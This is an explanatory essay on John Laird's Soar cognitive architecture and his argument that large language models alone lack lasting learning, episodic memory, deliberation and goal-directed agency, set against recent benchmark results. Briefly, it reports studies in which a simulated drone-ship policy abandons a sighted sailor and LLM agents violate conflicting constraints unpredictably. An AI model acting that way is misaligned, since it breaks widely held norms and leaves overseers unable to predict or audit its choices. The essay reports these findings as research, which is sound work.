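# John Laird's argument on what large language models lack for general intelligence

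## John Laird, the Soar architecture and his claim about language models

John Laird is a computer scientist who has spent about forty years building Soar, a software framework for artificial agents with humanlike abilities. In recent years he and his co-authors have also written about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They see an LLM as a valuable source of knowledge but not a complete mind. They argue that it does not learn anything lasting from its own experience, keep a record of what has happened to it, or deliberate and pursue goals as an agent must. If they are right, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and perform the breadth of tasks that people can, will require more than bigger language models.

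Laird received his PhD in 1985 from Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked with Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI. The two of them and Paul Rosenbloom had begun Soar in the first half of the 1980s. Laird then taught at the University of Michigan for 36 years and is an emeritus professor of engineering there, according to AI and You, a podcast that interviewed him in 2024. He was a founder of the company Soar Technology, and in 2018 he shared the Herbert A. Simon Prize for Advances in Cognitive Systems. He now co-directs the Center for Integrated Cognition in Ann Arbor, where several of his co-authors on language models also work.

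Laird's group is still active, and it uses LLMs even though it criticizes them. Soar's *Publications* page lists a new paper by Laird and three colleagues for the 2026 Conference on Artificial General Intelligence. At the 45th Soar workshop, Laird spoke on metacognition (reasoning about one's own knowledge and thinking), and his colleague Robert Wray gave two talks on agents that run on LLMs (Soar, 2025).

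### What a cognitive architecture is

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes from which programmers can build agents for many different tasks. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) describes a cognitive architecture as "task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes, and applies an agent's knowledge", and as a general theory of intelligence in the form of working software. He writes that the hard part of designing one is providing enough structure to make behavior coherent and purposeful while leaving enough flexibility for the agent to adapt to its tasks and surroundings by learning.

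Soar separates architecture from knowledge. The architecture is the same in every Soar agent, whether the agent controls a robot or a character in a computer game. Each agent has its own knowledge, in the form of rules, facts and experiences, some of which its programmers supply and some of which it acquires itself. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) treat it as a general principle that any capability comes from architecture and knowledge together. Much of the case against relying on LLMs rests on this distinction. Laird's group accepts that an LLM holds an enormous amount of knowledge, but thinks the main thing it lacks is machinery for using that knowledge and adding to it.

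In *Thinking About Thinking*, Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird (2022) mention a survey that found nearly 50 cognitive architectures in active use. Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) finds them similar in structure but different in purpose. ACT-R's developers mainly want to model human behavior, while Soar's mainly want to build general AI agents with complex abilities, though each system has also been used for the other's purpose. Laird's view of LLMs is therefore largely an engineer's. He borrows from psychology but judges an agent by whether it can do its job.

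### How Soar's parts connect

Soar's central component is working memory, a short-term store for what the agent perceives, its goals, its unfinished reasoning and any hypothetical situations it is considering. Soar also has three long-term memories. Procedural memory holds skills as if-then rules. Semantic memory holds facts about the world and the agent itself. Episodic memory holds particular past experiences.

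Semantic and episodic memory each have a buffer, a reserved area of working memory for sending requests and receiving answers. So do the motor system, which carries out physical actions, and the spatial-visual system, which handles images and geometry and lets the agent manipulate an imagined scene. Perception adds its results to working memory in the same way.

Procedural memory controls all this through rules that fire in parallel whenever their conditions match the contents of working memory. Each rule does only part of the work of choosing or carrying out an operator, which is any action or mental step, such as rolling a robot forward, adding two numbers or looking up a fact. In many other rule-based programs, a rule is itself the action, and the program picks one rule at a time. In each cycle of Soar, new input arrives, rules add detail to the description of the situation and propose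 and compare operators, a fixed procedure selects one, further rules apply it, and commands go out to the other modules. If the rules do not settle the choice, Soar opens a separate workspace and reasons about what to do.

Laird explains the flow of information with a three-part exercise, which his colleague James Boggs programmed as a Soar agent. The first instruction is to imagine the word WOW. Perception turns the spoken instruction into symbols. Language rules parse them, fetch the meaning of each word from semantic memory, and put a command into working memory. Other rules pass the command to the spatial-visual system, which brings up a picture of the word. The second instruction, to turn the picture upside down, travels the same route, and the spatial-visual system recognizes MOM using a long-term store of visual patterns. The third instruction is to say when you last saw that person's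 sister. Rules query semantic memory for your mother's sister, then query episodic memory for the most recent time you saw her, and build an answer from the results.

The last step matters for the argument about LLMs because general knowledge, however large, does not include when a particular agent last saw its aunt. If the agent kept no record, it has to guess.

Soar also rests on Laird's hypothesis that there are enough regularities above the level of neurons to capture what the human mind does. Most knowledge in Soar therefore takes the form of symbols that a programmer can read, with numbers attached that bias what the agent retrieves and learns. An LLM's knowledge is instead spread across the numerical weights of a network. But the missing capacities that Laird and his co-authors list are about what a system can do, so someone who thinks Soar is wrong to rely on symbols could still accept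 the list.

Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom, who between them had worked on Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, found the three similar enough to write down what they share. They named the result the Common Model of Cognition, and Rosenbloom and colleagues liken it to the Standard Model of particle physics. The Common Model has a central working memory, through which modules for perception, action, skills and facts interact while running in parallel. Procedural memory selects a single action on each cycle. Learning is automatic, so the agent does not decide what to store. The model specifies functions and connections but not mechanisms. Its original version had a single long-term memory for both facts and experiences. Soar already had a separate episodic memory, but Laird and colleagues did not propose adding one to the Common Model until 2025, as part of their extension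 for metacognition. They note that ACT-R and Sigma still have no such store. The consensus among architecture builders therefore supports an episodic memory less strongly than it supports components such as working memory.

### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

1. General intelligence needs certain capacities, working together in one system.
2. An LLM alone supplies only some of them.
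3. So an LLM alone is not enough for general intelligence.

The premises come from separate papers, and the conclusion comes from putting them together.

Premise 1 is clearest in an article Rosenbloom and colleagues wrote for general readers in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The human brain, they write, is a set of regions with different properties that together supply the basic abilities of a mind, rather than a uniform mass of neurons or a collection of single-purpose programs. People perceive and act. They hold the present situation in a short-term memory and keep their skills, facts and past experiences in long-term ones. They reason, make decisions, have emotions and motives, and learn from what they perceive and experience. An AGI, on their view, would have to combine many kinds of skill and knowledge, deal with people and other AGIs in physical and social settings,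 and learn flexibly and efficiently from doing so.

Yet the same article grants, in a single sentence, that AGI might conceivably come from an approach fundamentally different from human intelligence. The authors describe the human mind as their chosen source of inspiration, partly because it is the only system that has proved capable of general intelligence. The concession is important because one working example can show that a design works, but not that every other design fails. The article also reports that the Common Model predicts patterns of communication in the brain better than leading neuroscience models do, but this evidence about brains does not show what a machine must have.

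Premise 1 is still defensible if it is read as a claim about functions. A machine that can do the range of things people do will have to retain what it learns, recall what it promised, and choose among courses of action, whatever it is made of. A single large network that did all of this would satisfy the premise, and Soar's division into modules would be one of several possible designs. This claim is weaker than "build it like a mind" and much easier to defend, and it is enough for the argument.

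The 2022 article also has an early version of premise 2, which has aged badly. It warns that AIs which produce fluent text can give a false impression of a mind at work, and calls them "specialized systems that carry out narrowly defined tasks". The most versatile AIs it names are AlphaZero and Gato, which it says could handle only tasks of a single kind, such as game-playing. It contrasts these with Rosie, a Soar agent that takes instruction in English from a human teacher. Rosie has learned 60 puzzles and games, can transfer what it learns from one game to another, and has learned to control a mobile robot that fetches packages and patrols buildings. Sixty puzzles and games is a tiny range compared with what any current LLM can attempt, so Rosie is more useful as evidence that an agent can learn a new task from a conversation and a little practice.

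The charge of narrowness did not last long, even within Laird's own group. In October 2023 he published a short symposium paper, *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, with Wray, Steven Jones, James Kirk and Peter Lindes. They observe that people keep finding uses for LLMs that look qualitatively different from prediction, such as critiquing an article or planning a task, and conclude that better prediction of language seems to support a wide variety of cognitive functions. After that, the case against LLMs had to be that they leave out certain kinds of thing, rather than that they do only one.

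According to the 2023 paper, LLMs are impressive at retrieving information that fits the context, but they lack some of what a cognitive agent requires, including perceptual processing, decision-making, planning, and reasoning about space, time and reasoning itself. They also don't support lasting online learning, which happens while the agent acts. The paper also raises a problem of grounding. An agent's knowledge should connect to its own experiences, senses and movements, but an LLM's knowledge comes from language and perhaps collections of images, not from the agent's own experience.

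Laird and colleagues credit LLMs with learning that usually carries over to new but similar situations. They admit that the learning mechanisms in existing architectures have not yet shown the flexible, similarity-based prediction that LLMs offer. They also suggest that an LLM is close enough to a semantic memory that it might replace one, though it could not replace an episodic memory.

The paper states the list in two sentences of its introduction and reports no experiment to support it. The list is the judgment of five experienced builders of agents about models of GPT-4's generation, from before developers began training LLMs to reason at length before answering. The entries on planning and reasoning are the most likely to be outdated by that change. The entry on lasting learning depends less on how well a model reasons, since even a model that reasons very well can go through a day of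 use without any change to its weights.

A second list, from the same month, overlaps heavily with the first. It comes from a report Laird helped write on the symposium where the paper appeared, a meeting of about 60 people on combining cognitive architectures with generative models. Colter, Laird and colleagues report that the discussion groups thought LLMs make up false information, have no persistent memory beyond their input window, cannot learn incrementally, cannot reason through and revise their output, lack metacognition, and take massive resources to train. Most of the participants came from the cognitive architecture side, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

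Most of this record can be summarized under four headings: lasting learning, episodic memory, deliberation and goal-directed agency. Lasting learning is explicit in the 2023 paper. Deliberation is nearly as explicit, since it combines decision-making, planning and reasoning, which the paper lists by name. Episodic memory takes a small inference. The paper does not list it among the things LLMs lack, but says an agent would need episodic memory even if it also had an LLM-like memory, and the symposium report criticizes the lack of persistent memory. Goal-directed agency takes the most inference. The basis for it is the remark that LLMs lack what a "cognitive agent" requires, along with the place of goals in Soar's working memory. Perception, which comes first in the paper's list, falls outside the four headings.

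Laird has also discussed these subjects in interviews, though the published show notes list only the topics, not his positions. According to the notes for his two-part conversation with AI and You, the first part covered decision loops, symbolic and neural models, and how LLMs reason. The second covered the relation of cognitive architectures to AGI, explainability, Turing tests, the next ten years, how to recognize AGI, and metacognition. In May 2026 he spoke with the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell for a podcast on the history of the field. The notes on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *John Laird* (2026) page describe his forty-year effort to build an agent with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

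The word "alone" in premise 2 limits the argument to LLMs without added components. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a system called Generative Agents by adding an episodic memory to an LLM. Laird and colleagues already accepted in 2023 that this addition produced persistent learning and changes in behavior, although the LLM itself did not change. Today's LLM agents, which run a model in a loop with tools and often with stored memory, are also more than an LLM alone. If one of them turns out to be generally intelligent because engineers added a memory and a control loop, Laird can fairly say that this is roughly what he recommended. A generally intelligent LLM without these additions would count against his argument.

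## Reasoning deliberately and pursuing goals

Of the items on the 2023 list, planning and reasoning are where LLMs have changed most. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom originally built Soar to do both. Following one decision through Soar shows fairly precisely what Laird's group means by deliberation, and so what an LLM would have to do to match it.

### One decision in Soar

Laird divides Soar's decision cycle into five phases:

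1. Input: new data from the senses, and answers to any earlier memory requests, arrive in working memory.
2. Elaboration: rules fire in parallel until no more of them match. Some add detail to the situation. A robot might have a rule that marks any object within 8 inches as close enough to pick up, so that other rules need not check the distance again. Other rules propose operators, and others compare the proposals.
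3. Selection: a fixed procedure reads the comparisons and picks one operator.
4. Application: rules for that operator carry it out, by changing working memory or writing a command for the motors.
5. Output: the commands go out to the other modules, and the cycle starts again.

Soar records the comparisons as preferences. A preference can rank one operator above another, mark an operator as best or worst, or reject it. It can also be a number that estimates future reward, but Soar uses these numbers only if the other preferences don't settle the choice. A programmer can therefore forbid collisions from the start and let the robot learn by trial and error how fast to drive.

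Anything a rule adds during elaboration lasts only while the rule's conditions hold. If a rule has proposed rolling forward and someone steps into the robot's path, the proposal disappears without further reasoning. Laird says an agent must make about one decision every 50 milliseconds to behave in real time, and that Soar does this even with millions of items in long-term memory.

Often the rules do not determine Soar's next step, and it reaches an impasse. The three main kinds occur when the rules propose no operator, when they propose several without enough preferences to choose among them, and when no rule can directly carry out the selected operator, such as fetching something from another room.

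In each case Soar opens a substate, a temporary workspace linked to the original state. The agent runs the same decision cycle inside the substate and can try things out without changing the original state. If it gets stuck there too, Soar opens another substate below. The cycle keeps running at every level, so as soon as a choice becomes possible higher up, Soar makes it and throws away the substates underneath.

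Soar plans without a separate planning module. When an agent cannot choose between operators, it uses a substate to imagine the effect of each one and compare the results. If it imagines several moves ahead, it is searching much as a chess program does. To do this, it needs a model of what its operators do, which somebody has to supply or the agent has to learn.

### A mug and a full cupboard

Suppose someone tells a household robot running Soar to put a mug in the cupboard. Language rules turn the instruction into a goal in working memory, which is for the mug to be inside the cupboard. A rule that tests for this goal proposes an operator for storing the mug, and Soar selects it. No rule can carry out the whole operator at once, so Soar reaches an impasse and creates a substate, where the robot works through smaller operators: grasp the mug, go to the cupboard, open the door.

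The camera now shows a full shelf. The rule that proposes placing the mug requires free space, so it does not fire. Other rules propose stacking the mug on top of another one, moving a bowl to the next cupboard, or leaving the mug on the counter. The robot has no preference among the three, so it reaches a second impasse and Soar opens a second substate below the first. There the robot tries each option on a copy of the situation. In its imagined scene, the stacked mug sticks out too far for the door to close. Leaving the mug on the counter does not achieve the goal, but moving the bowl makes enough room.

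The robot creates a preference for moving the bowl, which settles the choice, and Soar deletes the second substate. Soar can also keep the result as a new rule for next time, through a process called chunking. The robot moves the bowl, the rule for placing the mug now fires, and the robot puts the mug inside. Once the mug is inside, a last rule matches and removes the goal.

Soar has no special structure for goals. This goal is an ordinary entry in the top state of working memory, which outlasts every substate. Until a rule removes it, the rules that test for it keep matching and proposing things to do about it, and this alone keeps the robot at work. The robot can also change course while it deliberates. If someone takes a plate out while the robot is still comparing its options, the rule for placing the mug fires. If another rule gives placing a mug priority over rearranging the shelf,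 the robot stops deliberating and puts the mug in.

The example makes Soar look slightly more capable than it is, because somebody had to write the rules about stacking mugs and moving bowls. In 2022, Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities and gave eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two a "no", one of them for commonsense knowledge. He felt that Soar most lacked the ability to develop on its own from a core of innate knowledge into an agent capable across many tasks. Even Rosie, the agent that learns games from instruction, does not get far without a person closely guiding it.

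### What LLMs do instead

An LLM also runs in a cycle, but a much simpler one. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program running the network then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Nothing in this cycle corresponds to an impasse. If the network has no good continuation, it spreads the probabilities more evenly, and the program picks a token anyway. The goal comes from the prompt and can affect the output for as long as it remains in the model's input.

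Reasoning models use the same cycle more effectively. Developers train them to write out intermediate steps before they answer, in which they can list options, follow one, find a mistake and go back. The written steps serve as a working memory, and something much like a substate occurs in them. LLM agents add tools and an outer loop, in which the model writes a plan, runs a command, reads the result and revises the plan. The goal is in the instructions, and often also in a to-do list that the agent keeps in a file. If such a system is given a description of the full cupboard, it can suggest the bowl, the stack and the counter without anyone having written a rule about crockery, which puts it well ahead of Soar on this point.

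METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how far this ability extends. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated the time horizons of a series of models on mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best model of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour, and time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Later models have time horizons well over an hour. Even an hour of skilled software work is hard to finish without breaking it into parts and recovering from mistakes.

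Mathematics is another example. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and nobody gave them the steps. AI systems have since solved open research problems.

Laird and colleagues claimed in 2023 that LLMs lack planning and decision-making. That claim no longer holds as stated, and neither does the complaint from that year's symposium that LLMs cannot reason through and revise their output. Tools and an outer loop make an LLM agent more than an LLM alone, but the network itself produces the intermediate steps, and these improved through training rather than through the addition of a planner.

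These results don't address other items on the 2023 list. A robot that has to catch a falling mug has no time to write out its reasoning, and neither software tasks nor proofs test action at that speed or reasoning about physical space. Time horizons are defined by a 50% success rate, which would be far too low for a household robot. People also supplied the goals for both the software tasks and the proofs, so the results don't show whether an LLM agent can form worthwhile goals of its own over a long existence. Soar hasn't shown that it can do this either.

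Wray, Kirk and Laird examine the resemblance between older agents and LLM agents in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, which Soar's publications page lists under 2025. A cognitive design pattern is a way of organizing an agent's functions that recurs across architectures built by different people. Their approach is to look for the patterns of older systems in LLM agents and treat any missing ones as likely gaps and subjects for research.

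LLM agents have obvious counterparts to Soar's loop of taking in the situation, choosing and acting, and to its splitting of large operators into smaller ones. They match Soar less closely in how they drop commitments. Soar automatically withdraws a proposal when the facts behind it change, but an LLM agent's outdated plan stays in its text and can keep influencing the model until the model writes a replacement.

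### Reasoning about one's own reasoning

Reaching an impasse involves a simple form of metacognition, since the agent recognizes that its own knowledge has run out. Laird still rated Soar only "partial" on metacognition in 2022, because its substates serve mainly to reason about actions and not about, say, how much the agent knows. In 2025, Laird and colleagues proposed extending the Common Model to cover a wider range of metacognition. Some architectures put metacognition in separate modules that monitor the rest of the system. Laird and colleagues instead want the same memories and cycle to handle all reasoning, which would count as metacognitive only when it is about the agent itself.

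For that to work, information about the agent's own processing has to reach working memory. They propose an episodic memory, which lets the agent review its earlier reasoning. They also propose that every module should report on its own processing, which could include whether a retrieval failed, how certain a result is, or whether an answer seems to be stored but can't be retrieved. Finally, they want a way to represent hypothetical situations so that the agent can apply its ordinary knowledge to them without mistaking them for the current situation. Soar's substates already provide this.

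One example is an agent playing the word game Wordle. It retrieves "tripe" from semantic memory, along with information that the word is uncommon. It then searches episodic memory for an occasion when "tripe" was the answer. The search finds no such occasion, but the episodic memory module signals that the word is very familiar. The agent reasons that a word both uncommon and familiar has probably been a Wordle answer before, so it discards "tripe".

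Another example is a one-armed robot that opens and closes the refrigerator for each item when putting away leftovers. When its instructor says it needs to improve, the robot replays the episode, finds that it kept returning to exactly the same situation, and learns to leave the door open until every item is stored.

A reasoning model can do some of this because it can read its own intermediate steps and comment on them, but it has no standard equivalent of the module reports. Token probabilities carry some information about the network's confidence, but the program does not normally feed them back for the model to reason about. Suppositions and facts also appear in the same stream of text, distinguished only by their wording.

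The proposal is a framework with examples worked out on paper, and the authors report no experiments. The same four authors have a follow-up paper, *Unified, Comprehensive Metacognition within the Common Model of Cognition*, in press for the 2026 AGI conference. Laird was due to give a keynote at AAAI's *METACOG-26* (2026), a symposium on artificial metacognition held that November.

### Events outside the design

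An agent in trouble may not have time to deliberate. Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, consider how an agent should respond to events its designers did not plan for. Some of these are more extreme versions of familiar events, as when a self-driving car trained at ordinary speeds has to go well over 100 miles an hour. In others, the agent receives the relevant data but cannot interpret it, as when a lane-following camera has never been trained on snow. In the worst case, a car is near a volcano and its sensors cannot tell lava from rock, so it will steer around both in the same way.

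Wray and colleagues set eight requirements for such an agent. It has to survive the first encounter, since there may not be a second, and cope with actions it cannot undo and facts it cannot observe. It has to pursue several long-running objectives, change its strategies as the world changes, and react as quickly as the situation requires. It should continue its mission during the first encounter and do better at the next one.

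Wray and colleagues find that no existing method meets all eight. Extended deliberation may be too slow. A fixed fallback, such as a drone returning to base, abandons the mission. Broad prior knowledge, the closest thing in their survey to an LLM, cannot cover everything in an open world. This last objection is true but not very strong, because it applies to every agent, and the more a model knows, the fewer events fall outside its knowledge. Wray and colleagues offer no data on how often a 2026 model meets something truly outside its knowledge.

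Wray and colleagues' own suggestion comes from appraisal theory, which psychologists use to explain emotion. An appraisal is a quick, general judgment of a situation, such as how new or urgent it is, whether it helps or hinders the agent's goals, and how much control the agent has. The agent would use these judgments to choose how to make a decision, for instance whether to get away at once or stop and plan. They have not built this, but present it as a hypothesis and argue requirement by requirement that it could work.

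### Conflicting constraints

Appraisal might help an agent judge how quickly to decide, but it does not determine which of two incompatible instructions the agent should follow. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) address that problem in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, the group's most direct work on AI alignment, by which they mean behavior that looks reasonable to human observers and fits their expectations, laws and norms. The paper appeared in March 2026 in a special track on alignment at the AAAI conference.

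They assume that training cannot remove every conflict in advance, because many conflicts come from circumstances rather than the rules. For example, two orders can be compatible until there is only enough fuel to carry out one of them. The agent then has to recognize that the conflict is new, work out what kind it is, look for relevant information, compare courses of action, and check whether the chosen one is working.

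Jones and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated drone ship. In one scenario, the ship is hurrying back to port when, 20 nautical miles out, it gets a report that a sailor has gone overboard somewhere behind it. It can safely go back about 10 miles. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a policy that weighs the value of a rescue against the value of getting home. When well tuned, this policy does fairly well at both, but it sometimes turns the ship for home after spotting the sailor. That violates a widespread norm that rescue becomes a duty once the victim is in sight. A policy that never abandons a sailor it has spotted performs almost as well overall.

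In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the drone ship can save only one. Ranking the rules by importance doesn't help, because the same duty applies to all four ships. Over 1,000 runs, the drone ship prevented more ransom when it combined each merchant's ransom value with the chance of arriving in time than when it went to the nearest ship or the most valuable one. Command then sends a memo saying that smaller merchants are getting water cannons to defend themselves. If the drone ship ignores the memo, it wastes effort on ships that don't need help. The agent also needs a way to judge the quality of its information, because how far it should trust such news depends on the source.

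The researchers derive seven kinds of knowledge that an agent needs from these cases, including knowledge of norms, of what its actions can achieve in unusual settings, and of which information will help resolve the conflict. They claim that all seven are necessary but do not claim that they are sufficient. The simulations compare decision rules that the researchers wrote, with the useful information already available, so they do not test whether any agent, Soar or LLM, would find that information itself. The researchers also did not ask people what the ship ought to do.

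The requirements apply to agents of any design, and an LLM starts with much of what they call for. For example, its training data includes many accounts of rescue at sea. But an LLM agent may not apply this knowledge consistently. In *Who Decides the Trade-off*, Yamazaki (2026) ran 2,956 probes on two frontier LLMs and argues that when an agent cannot satisfy all its constraints, random sampling determines which one it violates, so nobody can predict or audit the outcome. In Soar, an engineer can trace a choice back to the preferences behind it, although Soar also chooses partly at random when only numeric preferences remain.

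## Learning from experience and remembering it

Laird's group thinks an agent needs to learn from its experience and remember it, and that an LLM alone can do neither. Once the household robot has made room on a full shelf, for example, it should be able to do the same next week without working everything out again, and to tell someone where it put the bowl.

### The case against LLM learning

Developers train an LLM offline, adjusting the network's weights in batches on a huge amount of text, and then release the finished model. In their 2023 symposium paper, Laird and colleagues object that an agent cannot learn everything it needs before it starts work. It will encounter new tasks and new people with their own preferences, probably more than once, so it has to remember what it learns.

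LLMs can adapt to new material in two ways, and Laird and colleagues consider both inadequate. One is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a rule or a format from its prompt. The weights stay the same, and the effect ends when the text leaves the model's input. The researchers think it odd to call this learning, because the adaptation is only temporary.

The other is fine-tuning, further training of a trained model on new data. Laird and colleagues say that it does not happen online (while the model is in use), and that repeated fine-tuning risks losing what the model learned for earlier tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network keeps all its knowledge in the same weights, so a change that improves its answers on one subject can worsen its answers on another.

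The objection to in-context learning depends partly on what "learning" means. Someone who learns a card game on holiday and forgets it by Christmas did learn it, though an agent that forgot its job that quickly would not be much use. The objection to fine-tuning concerns usual practice, which the paper describes a little too narrowly. It says developers retrain only a network's final layers, but they often change weights throughout the network. They could also fine-tune a model after every new fact. Experiments can test whether the model would keep its older knowledge, and researchers have run some since the paper was published.

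### Soar's four ways of learning

Soar learns skills mainly through chunking, which starts automatically whenever reasoning in a substate produces a result. As Laird explains in his 2022 overview, Soar traces back through the rules that led to the result and collects the facts about the original situation that those rules relied on. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action.

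In the mug example, the result was a preference for moving the bowl, so the new rule might be to prefer that move when the goal is to store a mug, the shelf is full, and a bowl on it would fit in the next cupboard. The reasoning did not depend on the mug's color, so the rule works for a mug of any color. The next time the robot faces such a shelf, the rule fires and the robot does not have to work out what to do. Soar does not use chunking when numeric preferences determined a choice within the substate, because the same reasoning might lead to a different result next time.

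Reinforcement learning adjusts the rules that create numeric preferences, which are Soar's estimates of future reward. After an operator runs, Soar adds the reward it received to the discounted reward it expects from the next operator, and moves the old estimate part of the way toward that total. If a robot gets less reward the longer it takes to reach an object, it gradually learns when to drive fast and when to slow down and turn. Programmers write the rules that define the reward.

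Soar has no automatic learning for semantic memory, its store of facts. An agent has to store a fact deliberately, such as the location of a room it has just discovered, or its programmers can load facts in advance from an existing database. This departs from the Common Model's principle that learning is automatic, and Laird includes automatic semantic learning among the types of learning that Soar still lacks.

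Episodic learning is fully automatic. At the end of every decision, Soar saves a snapshot of the top state of working memory, but not the substates. To recall an episode, the agent describes part of a situation, such as holding the blue bowl. Soar retrieves the best match, favoring recent episodes, and the agent can then step forward or backward in time. Episodic memory does not generalize, but agents have used it to learn what their actions do and to work out afterward where they went wrong.

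### Remembering a promise

Laird and colleagues use promises to illustrate why an agent needs both particular memories and general knowledge. An agent with an episodic memory can remember exactly what it promised someone, while a network trained on the agent's experiences can predict what sort of promise the agent, or anyone else, would usually make in such a situation.

Suppose the robot has told one member of the household that it will leave her grandmother's bowl where it is. A network trained on many days of tidying might correctly predict that the robot usually agrees to requests about fragile things. But if she asks what it promised about the bowl, she is asking about one conversation. An answer based on what the robot usually does could be wrong, and it might sound just as confident as a right one. The general knowledge is more useful when a guest makes a request nobody has made before,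 since no stored episode will match.

This is the paper's most persuasive argument because it doesn't depend on any view about symbols or the human brain. LLMs sometimes reproduce passages of their training text exactly, so the two kinds of memory are not completely distinct. But an agent that has to keep promises needs a dependable way to look them up.

### A Transformer as a new memory for Soar

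Soar records particular events but generalizes poorly from them. Laird and colleagues therefore propose adding a Transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, as another long-term memory. This network would learn to predict the agent's next percept, thought or action instead of the next piece of text.

The network's training data would come from working memory, which perception and the other memories keep changing, often in several ways at once. After each wave of changes, Soar would train the network to predict what comes next. The network would put its predictions in a separate buffer so that the agent's rules could use them without confusing them with facts. The agent could ask for a prediction about a particular subject, or all of working memory could serve as a constant prompt that produces predictions without a request. With good predictions, the agent could notice unusual events,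 foresee the effects of an action, and prepare for what was coming.

The authors are frank about the obstacles:

- Working memory is a graph, a web of linked symbols, and many parts of it can change at the same moment. A standard Transformer takes a sequence of tokens. Versions for graphs exist, but researchers have generally trained them on graphs that stay fixed.
- Nobody knew whether a Transformer trained one experience at a time would settle on anything useful, or whether catastrophic forgetting would ruin it.
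- LLMs learn from enormous amounts of data and go over it repeatedly. An agent lives through each event once, and even people need years of experience to learn complex skills.
- The network would have to keep up with the world. Soar's inner loop takes less than a millisecond, and although Soar can carry on while a slow memory works, a prediction that arrives after the event is useless.
- The agent would also need to know what to do with the predictions, and somebody might have to supply that knowledge.

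The paper proposes a fallback in case online training proves impractical. A robot works for eight hours a day, using what its network already knows, in-context learning, and Soar's other memories. While idle, it replays the day's episodes to fine-tune the network, and during longer breaks it retrains the network on its stored episodes. The paper compares the nightly replay to the way people consolidate memories in sleep. It criticizes fine-tuning earlier, but episodic memory makes the method safer because the robot can practice old experiences along with new ones.

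The paper proposes a design but reports no implementation, so it does not show that the design works. Others have since tried something close to the fallback with LLMs. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that updates a model's weights by rehearsing experiences collected while the model was in use.

### How much Soar has learned

Rosie is the best evidence that Soar's learning works. Its 60 puzzles and games include tic-tac-toe, sudoku and river-crossing puzzles. Rosie learns each game from a person's explanation of the goal, the legal moves, what counts as failure, and any special terms, such as what "captured" means in that game. It is designed to generalize from a single teaching session, without many examples.

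Soar can also keep large amounts of what it learns. It saves space in episodic memory by recording only the changes from one episode to the next. Laird, who worked with Nate Derbinsky and Justin Li in 2012 to study how this memory scales, writes that retrieving a recent episode takes the same time however many are stored, while retrieving an old one takes gradually longer as episodes accumulate. Some Soar agents have run continuously for 30 days.

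Laird rated Soar only "partial" on learning from experience, because programmers have to design an agent with learning in mind. Rosie starts with a lot of built-in knowledge and cannot form new abstract concepts by itself. Soar also has no general way to learn new perceptual categories or to predict how its surroundings will change. Those abilities are much of what the Transformer was supposed to provide.

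### Notes kept outside the model

LLM systems can keep information without changing their weights, by keeping earlier conversation in the input or by saving notes and retrieving them later. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do not accept these methods as a substitute for memory. They call long inputs and document retrieval "capability contortions", because these use a model's strengths to cover for a missing ability. They divide general intelligence into ten abilities, based on tests of human cognition, and score AI models against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling the name of someone met yesterday. Their website gives no scores for later models.

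Laird has less reason to dismiss notes. He can hardly object that they are stored outside the network, because Soar's episodic memory is also a separate store, which the agent searches with a query. By his standards, the agent has to learn from its experience and be able to find the right memory when it needs it.

The best models now learn very well within a single task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players must discover both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The best score was 99.9% when the software also preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With this second setup, at its maximum reasoning setting, the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.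 OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar benefit from condensing the history for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Unlike Rosie, GPT-6 Astra had no teacher to explain the games. Working out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people should count as learning. However, the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% came from changing what the system kept while using the same model, which supports Laird's view that the components around a network matter. The test also provides little evidence about long-term memory, since the notes have to last for only one game.

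Learning across a series of tasks is harder. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested models released earlier that year on sequences of related problems in six areas. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. An agent that remembers what it has found needs fewer searches as it goes on. Partway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned goes out of date.

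To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system with and without its accumulated experience. If a system's average score is A with experience and B without, and the highest possible score is M, its gain is (A − B) / (M − B). A gain of 100% would mean that experience raised the system to a perfect score. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in the input. With GPT-5.4, the full history gave a gain of 20.1%, a memory system called Mem0 gave 20.2%, and a notepad that the model edited itself gave 7.8%. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that they were wrong.

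A gain of 25.4% may be better than it sounds, because nobody knows how close to a perfect score an ideal learner could get. The sequences are also only tens of problems long, which favors keeping the full history. An agent that worked for years would eventually have too much history to fit in its input and would need to choose what to keep.

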